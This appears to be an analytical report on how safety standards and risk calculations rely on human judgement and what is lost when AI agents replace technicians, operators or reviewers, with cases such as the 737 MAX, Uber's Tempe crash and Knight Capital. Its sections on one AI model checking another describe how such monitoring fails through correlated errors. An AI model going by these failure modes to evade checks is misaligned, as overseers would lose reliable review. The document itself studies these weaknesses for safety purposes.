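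When a technician signs the valve-test form, the signature is also weak evidence that someone stood next to the tank that day and saw nothing alarming. The standards never required records to provide this evidence, and an agent's log doesn't. The log may contain far more readings and be more accurate, but an auditor used to signed forms could easily assume it also shows that someone was at the tank and saw nothing alarming.

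### Are the standards neutral about technology?

The shared text of ISO's management standards does not mention AI. Anastasopoulos (2026), who works for the accreditation body PJLA, defends this in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* as "a design principle" and not an omission. On this view, AI already fits into the existing clauses as a technology, a resource, a risk or a change, so committees can keep the standards stable and let each organisation apply them to whatever tools it uses.

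This view has considerable merit. A clause on machine learning written in 2015 would probably not have covered agents. The general clauses can also help. If the tank's owner treats the move from technician to agent as a change to its quality system, clause 6.3 requires it to consider the change's purpose and potential consequences, the reallocation of responsibilities, and how it will monitor and evaluate the result. Clause 6.1.2 requires action in proportion to the risks. A manager who took these clauses seriously would talk to the technician, hear about the rags and arrange for someone to inspect the housing every month.

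But the manager has to think of talking to the technician. The old procedure leaves out the extra work that Suchman described, so a manager who compares it with the agent's instructions will find no steps missing and may conclude that nothing important has changed. Treating the agent as a risk works only if someone notices what the person contributed, so managers also need judgement to apply the clause meant to catch the missing judgement.

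The text isn't neutral about who does the work, either. The clauses on competence and awareness still cover a task when a company replaces paper forms with tablets, but not when it replaces a technician with an agent. The defence that an agent is a resource holds for the clerical rows of the table. It holds fairly well for competence and knowledge, where a company can ask whether the agent works and how anyone knows, as it would with any resource. It fails for participation, getting away from danger and much of awareness, because calling an agent a resource doesn't give it a stake in the outcome. Whether "resource" is the right category is a separate question.

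Anastasopoulos's best examples come from standards that name AI. The main one is the draft of ISO/IEC 17024, which sets rules for bodies that certify people's competence. Its foreword lists new requirements for AI among the main changes. Anastasopoulos explains that a certification body may, for example, use AI to monitor an exam, but it must control bias, validate the outcomes, keep human oversight and tell candidates when they are dealing with AI. The draft defines AI as an "autonomous system that performs functions normally associated with human intelligence", which comes close to describing an executor.

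Anastasopoulos regards this draft as proof that explicit AI clauses can fit into a neutral framework. That seems right, but the draft also suggests that the committee didn't think its general clauses on competence and impartiality were enough. The new rules bind certification bodies, and there are no equivalent rules for a factory with an ISO 9001 certificate. The closest provisions appear in Stapleton's pre-publication preview of the new edition, which mentions a requirement to validate software for monitoring and measurement, and a discussion of emerging technologies in Annex A. Annex A doesn't add any requirements. Validation could catch a program that misreads the sensor, but not an agent that reads the sensor correctly and has no information about the rag.

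Another draft, ISO/IEC 17067, deals with assessments that a machine carries out entirely by itself. According to Anastasopoulos, it places responsibility on whoever designs, deploys or operates the tool. This determines who answers for a mistake afterwards. *Application of the Management System for Facilities and Activities*, a guide for nuclear sites, says individuals should take responsibility for quality and safety "while carrying out the work". An organisation can be fully accountable for an agent's work even if no one took that kind of care during it.

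The committee for medical-device standards has resisted general text of this kind. In 2016 it declined to use ISO's shared structure for ISO 13485, its quality standard, and Trevino thinks this is why regulators felt safe writing that standard into their rules. More specific text leaves less to judgement but is harder to change. The FDA, the American regulator, refers to the 2016 edition by name, so a new clause about agents would bind American manufacturers only after another round of rulemaking, which takes years.

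## Where do safety calculations count on a person to respond?

Equipment standards leave less open to interpretation than management standards do, and some include a figure for human judgement. Engineers estimate how likely a person is to notice a fault and deal with it, and they may require less of the machinery if that person is dependable. The figure is often rough, but it is written down, so anyone can ask where it came from and how the result changes if the person is no longer there.

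### Controllability in cars

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways a car's electronics could put people in danger and rate each one on three scales, according to Automotive IQ's *Car safety*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure runs from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (possible under most operating conditions). Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and depends on whether the driver, or someone else on the road, can prevent the injury. C2 means that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, a figure that Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes from the standard. C1 requires 99%, and C3 covers anything below 90%.

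Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Adding their digits reproduces the standard's table if none is zero. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose an electric car has stopped at a pedestrian crossing and a fault makes the motor push it forward. Someone could die, so the severity is S3. Drivers stop with people in front of them on most journeys, so the exposure is E4. If the driver's foot is already on the brake, and the brakes are stronger than the motor, almost everyone will hold the car still, so the controllability is C1. The three numbers add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. Now suppose the car holds itself at rest and the driver's foot is resting on the floor. The driver has to notice the movement, find the pedal and press it within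 about a metre. If fewer than 90% of drivers would manage that, the controllability is C3 and the total of 10 gives ASIL D. The fault is the same, but the engineers need much stricter development and testing because they expect less of the driver.

*Agonising Over ASILS*, a 2018 paper on the website of the motor maker Protean Electric, identifies controllability as the critical factor in these ratings. It also points out that the standard doesn't make clear how to support a chosen rating with evidence. The standard's examples pair driving situations with the driver behaviour that would avoid harm. They show what a driver should do, but not how many drivers would do it.

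The 90% figure refers to drivers of ordinary production cars. ISO's *Road vehicles*, the part of the standard that covers these ratings, leaves out special systems such as those designed for drivers with disabilities. It is also of little use when software does the driving, which is one reason committees have written separate standards for driverless vehicles.

### Layers of protection

Chemical plants and refineries often use layers of protection analysis, which estimates how often a chain of failures will end in an accident. Engineers start with how often something goes wrong and multiply that by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed.

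Suppose the site with the storage tank also has a pressure vessel. About once every ten years, a control fault feeds too much gas into it. An alarm sounds, and an operator is supposed to shut off the feed, but fails to do so once in 10 times. If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve should open, but it fails once in 100 demands. With these illustrative figures, the vessel bursts this often:

0.1 a year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years

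Without the operator, the sum is:

0.1 a year × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years

The operator therefore reduces the calculated accident rate by a factor of ten. If the company's limit is one accident in 10,000 years, it can't remove the operator without adding another safeguard that is at least as reliable. That may not be difficult, because an automatic cut-off would only have to fail no more than one time in 10.

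Multiplying the figures is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. An AI agent that controls the feed and also answers the alarm breaks this condition. If it overfeeds the vessel because it has misread the pressure, it will probably misread the pressure again when the alarm sounds. In the worst case it always does, and the calculation gives once in 1,000 years, the same as if nobody answered the alarm.

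Aviation regulators are more wary of such figures. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on assessing aircraft systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) updated in August 2024, lets manufacturers rely on pilots' actions in their safety assessments if service experience and human-factors evaluations support it. But the FAA "does not currently consider quantitative assessments of flightcrew errors to be feasible". An aircraft engineer therefore has to argue in words that the pilot will cope, whereas a chemical engineer may write 0.1 for an operator. The written argument avoids false precision, but it is harder to challenge than a number.

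### What an agent would have to prove

Suppose the site wants an agent to answer the alarm and wants to keep the credit that the safety calculation gives the operator. The agent has to fail no more than once in 10 demands. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10 would pass 28 trials in a row 5.2% of the time and 29 trials 4.7% of the time, so 29 trials without a failure support a rate of at most 1 in 10 at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at most 1 in 100 at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. If the agent fails once, supporting 1 in 10 takes 46 trials instead of 29. The testers have to fix the number of trials in advance, because they could otherwise keep going until the results looked good.

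The calculation also applies to people. To support a C2 rating by experiment alone, a carmaker would need to test 29 drivers and have all of them avoid harm. For a C1 rating, it would need 299 drivers who all avoided harm.

Running 29 trials on a simulator might take an afternoon. A human operator would rarely get that many drills on one alarm, so there could be better evidence that the agent is reliable than there was for the person it replaced. If the agent passed 299 trials, the site could claim that a burst would happen only once in 100,000 years.

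All of this depends on the trials having the same mix of situations as real emergencies. Nobody has a list of those situations, and a vessel with one control fault every ten years would take 290 years to produce 29 of them. Someone therefore has to invent the trials, and can only include situations they have thought of. Suppose the pressure sensor has frozen in one real emergency out of five, and the agent always fails when this happens and otherwise succeeds, so its true failure rate is 1 in 5. A representative set of 29 trials would have only about a 1 in 650 chance of missing the problem, but even 10,000 trials would miss it if the sensor worked in all of them.

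The lack of specifications that worries NCC Group also limits what testing can show, because testers don't know everything they should test for.

An agent may also respond differently after small changes in its surroundings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. It repeated the same task to see whether the result changed, and also made changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording an instruction or reordering the fields in a database. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Stronger models have come out since, but the distinction between repeating a task and changing its conditions still applies to them. Running one alarm scenario 29 times shows whether the agent handles that scenario consistently, but not what it will do after a software update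 changes the format of the alarm.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. The protection calculation has the same weakness. It counts one failure whether an agent ignores the alarm or responds by opening the feed wider, even though opening the feed makes the emergency worse.

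One advantage of testing an agent rather than people is that the agent in the trials can be identical to the one on duty. People differ, so a test of human operators has to represent the operators as well as the emergencies. Once the supplier changes the model, however, the earlier trials no longer count and testing has to start again.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing assessed the safety of the 737 MAX, it relied on assumptions about pilots that two crashes showed to be wrong. The main account here is *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, published in September 2019.

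The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors showed that the plane was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

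Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". As with an ASIL, the class determines how much the manufacturer has to prove. Under the FAA's current guidance, a major failure has to be "remote", while a catastrophic one has to be "extremely improbable" and must not result from the failure of any single part.

The "major" rating depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions:

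- Pilots readily recognise an input they didn't command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- They don't need exceptional skill or strength to do so.
- They act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls.
- They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls on all its models, not just for MCAS, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Here, Boeing expected the pilots to follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, in which they flip two switches to cut off the tail's electric motor and then adjust the tail by hand.

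Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator. Engineers made the tail move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots saw a wheel turning beside them, felt the controls grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing wanted to study the response regardless of the cause, so it didn't simulate a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore didn't have to deal with the other warnings that a bad sensor reading sets off on a real flight: the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

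On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and the stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain used the cutoff switches to turn off the electric tail adjustment, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew completed the flight by adjusting the tail by hand. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The repeated nose-down movements do not appear in the NTSB's account of that conversation.

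A different crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA responded in November with an emergency directive that described what a bad sensor reading could do and told pilots to use the cutoff switches and leave them off. Four months later, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left sensor jumped to 59 degrees above the right one. The pilots discussed the switches and apparently used them, as the directive instructed, but the nose was already too far down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

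The three crews responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, stressed in the NTSB's announcement that the report did not analyse the actions of the pilots in the crashes. On the first flight, human judgement saved the aircraft, but it took more time and experimenting than Boeing had assumed.

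### What regulators changed

The board made seven recommendations to the FAA (NTSB, 2019). Where Boeing and other manufacturers had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, they should consider every alert the pilots might face and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should warn foreign regulators, develop methods for testing such assumptions and write those methods into its rules. It should also set standards for systems that help pilots see what to do first, and require those systems on airliners. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the existing methods of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

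Congress changed the law in 2020. Starting the day after the FAA issues certain regulations, the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* will make manufacturers show that they have used realistic pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. A neighbouring section requires new airliner designs to have an alerting system that helps the crew to prioritise, but exempts applications made before 27 December 2020.

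The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the agency's criteria for assessing the safety of flight controls and other systems. Guidance from the same month tells manufacturers to identify and justify their assumptions, and to build in extra caution where they can't validate an important one. Boeing had already identified its assumptions about pilots, so the duty to justify them is the part that might have made a difference.

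Aircraft makers have also had to decide which pilots to test. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, addresses this in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025). Existing guidance called for a representative set of pilots but had no detailed criteria for choosing them. Test pilots usually have special training and have flown many types of aircraft, so airline pilots are generally a closer match for the people who will fly the finished plane. Airline pilots also differ in language, experience and physical size, and GAMA acknowledges that a sample covering all these differences is expensive and hard to arrange.

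The MAX redesign leaves pilots with less to work out. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), Congress required two changes across the fleet: an improved system for measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a way to turn off stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that five software checks compare each sensor's reading with the one expected in particular situations, such as take-off or after a bird strike. If a reading looks wrong, the software blocks or replaces it and shows the pilots which sensor has failed. A new switch lets them silence the stick shaker.

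Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the new checks would have caught every sensor failure in them. That is much better evidence than an assumption about pilots, although the records wouldn't include a kind of failure that has never happened. Boeing presents the switch as a backup for anything the checks miss, so pilots still have a role. The FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that newly certificated 737s must have the changes from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

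### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Because Boeing had written down its assumptions, investigators could compare them with the flight recorder data and find the FAA guidance that allowed them. For years, anyone at Boeing or the FAA could have tested those assumptions in a cockpit with many alarms going off, but the simulator trials for MCAS didn't do so. The trials also added the assumption, which wasn't on Boeing's list, that no other alarms would compete for the pilots' attention when the failure occurred.

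The management standards offer much less to check. If an agent takes over the valve test and a rag in the sensor housing later causes the tank to overflow, investigators won't find a written assumption that the technician would look inside the housing.

In aviation, at least one assumption of this kind is written down. The FAA allows manufacturers to assume that people will discover obvious failures during normal operation or maintenance, even when the task has another purpose. An airline that wanted an AI agent to do some of this work could look up the assumption and check whether it still held.

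The protection sum for the pressure vessel has a similar hidden assumption. Engineers would normally take figures such as one failure in 100 demands from the records of working plants, where people walk past the equipment and sometimes notice that a relief valve has started to corrode. Without those people, the valve may fail more often. If it fails once in 50 demands and there is no operator, the vessel bursts once in 500 years. That is twice as often as the engineers would expect if they removed the operator from the sum but kept the valve's failure rate at one in 100.

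## Do the standards treat an AI agent as a person, a tool or a supplier?

The storage tank's automatic valve needs software that reads the level sensor and stops the inflow. Suppose the valve's manufacturer has an AI agent write that software from a page of requirements. One requirement is "Close the valve when the level reaches 90%." The page doesn't specify what the software should do if the sensor stops sending readings, so the agent has to choose, and it makes the software keep using the last reading. That would be a normal choice for a wall display, but here it could let the tank overflow.

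Under IEC 61508, people must be competent, the company may have to qualify its tools, and it must evaluate and control the software it buys. Nobody wrote these rules with AI agents in mind, so which ones apply depends on whether the company classes an agent as a person, a tool or bought-in software.

### The agent as a tool

IEC 61508 divides development tools into three classes (EL-Sayed, 2024, *IEC 61508*). A T1 tool, such as a text editor, adds nothing of its own to the running software. A T2 tool, such as a program that scans code for faults, can miss a fault but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the running software. The valve agent would be a T3 tool, and would also be doing T2 work if it wrote the tests.

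CASS (2023), a template that assessors use alongside the standard, lists the evidence a company needs. The company must have documents that define how each T2 and T3 tool behaves. For a T3 tool, it must also show, from a history of successful use on similar work or from recorded tests, that the tool conforms to them. The company must also qualify every new version. To check a new compiler, for example, engineers might rebuild an older product with it, rerun the old tests and compare the results.

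This works for a compiler because the source code determines what the output should do. MISRA (2025), which publishes coding guidelines for critical systems, likewise compares automatic code generators to compilers because they translate a model that an engineer has already built. The valve agent starts from a page that leaves something out, so no document defines the correct output. Engineers could hold the AI model's random choices constant and get the same code every time, but they still wouldn't know whether that code should keep the last reading. Repeatability is a smaller problem, because the company can store the agent's code and compile that, as it would with a programmer's code.

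According to Analog Devices' summary, ISO 26262 bases its tool confidence level on two ratings, tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI2 unless the company can argue that a malfunction couldn't introduce or hide an error. Tool error detection runs from TD1, high confidence that an error will be prevented or caught, to TD3. A TI2 tool rated TD1 needs no qualification. Otherwise, the company can use four methods to qualify it: experience of using the tool, an evaluation of the vendor's development process, validation tests, or development under a safety standard. Experience and tests help only if the tool keeps behaving the same way, and tests also need a statement of what the tool is supposed to do.

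For aircraft software, DO-330 sets five levels of tool qualification. It applies when a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the output in the prescribed way. Qt, which sells tools for this market, describes qualification as proving that a tool behaves as intended, with documented objectives and test cases, so someone must first have written down the intended behaviour.

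Under both ISO 26262 and DO-330, a company can avoid qualifying the agent by checking its output thoroughly. A draft of the next IEC 61508 that EL-Sayed presented has a similar rule. For a code generator with the greatest impact on safety, the required confidence drops from level 4 to level 1 if the company can detect errors directly in the tool's input or output. This rule is sensible, but it makes safety depend almost entirely on the checking.

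### The agent as a person or a supplier

Under CASS, the software developer should review the safety requirements, understand their implications and agree with the integrity level assigned to the software. A competent programmer would probably have asked about the missing sensor readings. Treating the agent as a person at least makes this review part of its job, whereas a tool isn't expected to question its input.

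As under ISO 9001, the evidence of competence is weaker for an agent than for a person. An agent also can't be held accountable for its work. Companies assess competence one person at a time, and programmers have somewhat different weaknesses, but copies of one agent share the same weaknesses and could make the same wrong assumption about lost readings in every valve the company sells.

MISRA's 2025 guidelines for the C programming language treat AI-generated code like handwritten code and advise against using the looser rules for automatic generators, according to DEVOPSdigest. The testing firm Parasoft says the committee's reason is that AI-generated code lacks the deterministic guarantees of those generators. This leads to stricter checks on the code, but they don't establish whether the AI that wrote it was competent.

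If the agent is a supplier's product, ISO 9001 requires the company to evaluate the supplier, monitor its performance and re-evaluate it. The obvious supplier is the firm that sells the model. A contract could help with the problem of new versions by obliging that firm to give notice before it changes the model and to keep the old version available. But an audit of the firm would examine how it trains and tests models in general, while the valve's manufacturer supplied the instructions and files that shaped this particular code. A human subcontractor is easier to audit because the firm that signs the contract also writes the code.

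IEC 61508 also has rules for software that already exists. One route is to show that the software has worked well elsewhere. EL-Sayed calculates that it must run for three million hours without a failure to give 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in a million hours. A thousand copies could reach that total in about four months, but code that an agent has just written has no operating history. Another route requires a full specification, reviews of all parts of the code, and an analysis of every credible way it could fail. This route would suit the valve software well, because reviewers would examine the code regardless of who or what wrote it, and would very likely ask about a dead sensor. It would also take up much of the time the agent had saved.

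The valve's buyer may not know there is anything unusual to check, because the safety manual that CASS requires for bought-in software has to cover its configuration, assumptions and known issues, but not how much of the software a model wrote.

Committees now seem to be leaning towards the tool category. According to BSI, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". ELISA (2026), a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical systems, points to an appendix in the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The series isn't finished. Voting on a committee draft of the third part closed in April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In another presentation at its June workshop, ELISA advised keeping a human in the loop until the qualification standard catches up.

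### Help with the hazard analysis

An agent can affect safety without writing any code. EL-Sayed points out that a modelling tool with no code generation is T1, so IEC 61508 requires no qualification and no analysis of its errors, even if those errors would affect safety. A company could argue that an agent that drafts the hazard analysis for the tank is also T1.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that qualifying such an agent wouldn't solve the problem, because qualification assesses whether outputs are correct. Suppose the agent's list of hazards includes a stuck valve, a failed sensor and a power cut, and every entry is correct. An engineer who checks the list line by line will approve it, and may never think of the rag. Siddique calls this narrowing of the engineer's thinking the competence shadow.

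The paper divides a safety engineer's competence into five dimensions: domain knowledge, knowledge of the standards, experience of how systems fail in operation, understanding of the context, and judgement about risk. Siddique thinks language models are good mainly at work that depends on the standards. Engineers gain experience, an understanding of context and judgement by seeing over many years which of their predictions turn out to be right. Context can also change the correct answer. For example, an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is a low-severity hazard in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia.

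Siddique describes four ways an AI's draft weakens the engineer's review. The draft sets the terms in which the engineer thinks, and checking its entries takes time away from looking for missing ones. Engineers doubt hazards that the AI didn't find, and managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

The theory quantifies these effects. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer reviewed the AI's list and still found 85% of the hazards it had missed, the total would be about 95%. In Siddique's example, the four effects multiply that 85% by 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.1, and the total falls to 68%. If the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, the total is 90%. Three engineers and an AI that work separately and then combine their lists find 88%.

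Siddique chose these values as plausible and did not measure them in safety work. The comparison is also uneven, with three engineers in the separate arrangement and only one in the AI-first arrangement. With three reviewers, the same formula gives 73% for AI-first review. The formula also doesn't support Siddique's conclusion that the result depends entirely on how people use the tool and not on how capable it is, because it includes a level of AI capability above which AI-first review does no harm. The paper puts that level at 74%, although its formula and stated values give about 84%. An AI that found 90% of hazards would exceed both figures.

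Siddique's data come from earlier studies. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In a study of hazard analysis, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. The first result supports the idea that AI help can make people worse at a task, but the consultants weren't looking for hazards, and both studies used models that are now several generations old. Still, Siddique's advice to have engineers write their own list before they see the agent's is easy to follow and probably sound.

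### When two reviewers miss the same fault

If safety depends on checking, a company will be tempted to use a second agent to check the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, 10% × 10% = 1% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the faults the first missed, 10% × 60% = 6% get past both. Testing each reviewer alone wouldn't show which case applies.

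The 60% figure is invented, but language models have come close to it in at least one task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from different companies judged which of two answers was better. They were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With an error rate of 8%, this implies that one model repeats about 60% of another's errors (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). Adding more models may not help much, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to only about two independent models.

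*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models find faults, which is closer to a safety review than choosing between answers. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had to discard one set of records of uncertain origin and couldn't fully verify the other same-model reviews.

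Companies can also have several agents write the same program and let the versions vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and found that the versions often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

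Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. But that program had passed its 200 entry tests, so nobody would have known to remove it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that voting between versions of a program achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the versions. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which is a problem for safety software because it matters most in unusual conditions.

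The studies disagree about whether better models will share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, and Hossain and colleagues found more shared errors among leading models than among small open ones. The studies used different tasks, so both patterns could be real.

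IEC 61508 defines an assessor's independence by position, requiring an independent person, department or organisation depending on the stakes. This makes sense for people, who may go easy on a colleague or fear a manager. A model from another company would seem very independent by this measure, but Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The valve's manufacturer would learn more by planting known faults in old code and counting how many both agents miss. It should run the same test with its human reviewers, because none of these experiments measured how often an engineer misses the faults that an agent has missed.

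## What do incident reports show when machines take over people's tasks?

Planted faults would show the valve's manufacturer how often its reviewers miss something, but they would reveal less about what happens when a machine already doing the job meets a situation nobody planned for. The best evidence on that comes from incident reports. These reports can't show how often machines fail, but a good one shows what the machine did, step by step, and what the people around it expected.

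Another possible explanation for most incidents is that poor design, excessive permissions or missing backups would have caused a person to fail too. This explanation is much stronger for some of the five cases here than for others. Independent investigators wrote the main accounts of the first two cases, while the accounts of the other three come from companies involved in them.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

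On the night of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Company rules required the Uber employee behind the wheel to watch the road, take over if necessary and not use her phone, but she was streaming a television show on it.

The NTSB reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers hadn't allowed for people who cross the road away from a crossing. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was walking into the car's path.

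The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second at this point because it was worried about false alarms. Uber had also left emergency braking to the operator. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

A driver who stops paying attention soon drifts out of the lane. The test car in Tempe kept its lane without the operator's help, so her attention made no visible difference until it was needed. Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then removed the second person and gave their work, which included labelling events for the engineers, to the remaining operator. The second person's job description probably didn't include telling a colleague to put her phone away, but many people would have done so.

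The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Poor design explains much of this crash. The SUV came with Volvo's own automatic braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the braking avoided the collision in 17 of them, so a fairly simple device with no judgement would probably have saved Herzberg. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably also have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. As with the 737 MAX, the safety of the design depended on a human response, and in Tempe the operator's job made that response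 less likely.

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system. Such a system would have treated the move from two operators to one as a change to assess. But, as at the storage tank, someone would still have had to ask what the second operator did besides labelling events.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described what happened in an October 2013 order.

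In the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician had missed the eighth. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When trading opened, the switch started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

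Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them until the order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted filled shares and never tested Power Peg again. The move left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was filled. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades.

A human trader with an order for 500 shares stops at 500 without needing a written procedure. People also notice when a colleague is behaving strangely. Knight's staff could have noticed a problem before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. The tool that tracked the firm's positions depended entirely on somebody watching it.

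When people did step in, they made things worse. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no adequate procedures for handling an incident like this.

The rival explanation is strongest here. A technician made the original mistake, and a second technician might have caught it, but Knight's written procedures didn't require anyone to check the work. The account in which the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. An automatic cut-off at that amount would have contained most of the damage without anyone having to understand the problem.

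Automation mainly added speed. A confused human trader would have made a few bad trades before someone asked what was going on. The SEC is an independent regulator, but its findings are part of a settlement in which Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying them, so no court tested them.

### Waymo at the dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. California requires drivers to treat a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop. Waymo's driverless taxis followed that rule, but some stopped and stayed where they were, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

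Waymo said three days later that its taxis had passed through more than 7,000 unlit traffic lights on the day of the outage. At some junctions, though, a car would send a request for a remote worker to confirm its choice before it moved off. The outage caused a spike in these requests, the staff fell behind, and the cars waited. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

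The all-way stop rule settles who goes first when cars arrive one at a time. When they arrive together, drivers work it out by waving, nodding and edging forward a little. Human drivers at many junctions can do this at the same time because each uses their own judgement. Waymo's cars could also draw on human judgement, but they had to wait in a queue for it.

In an invented example, ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute and normally receive five a minute between them. If a power cut raises that to 20, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. As with the pressure vessel's safeguards, the requests are not independent, because a single power cut triggers many of them at once.

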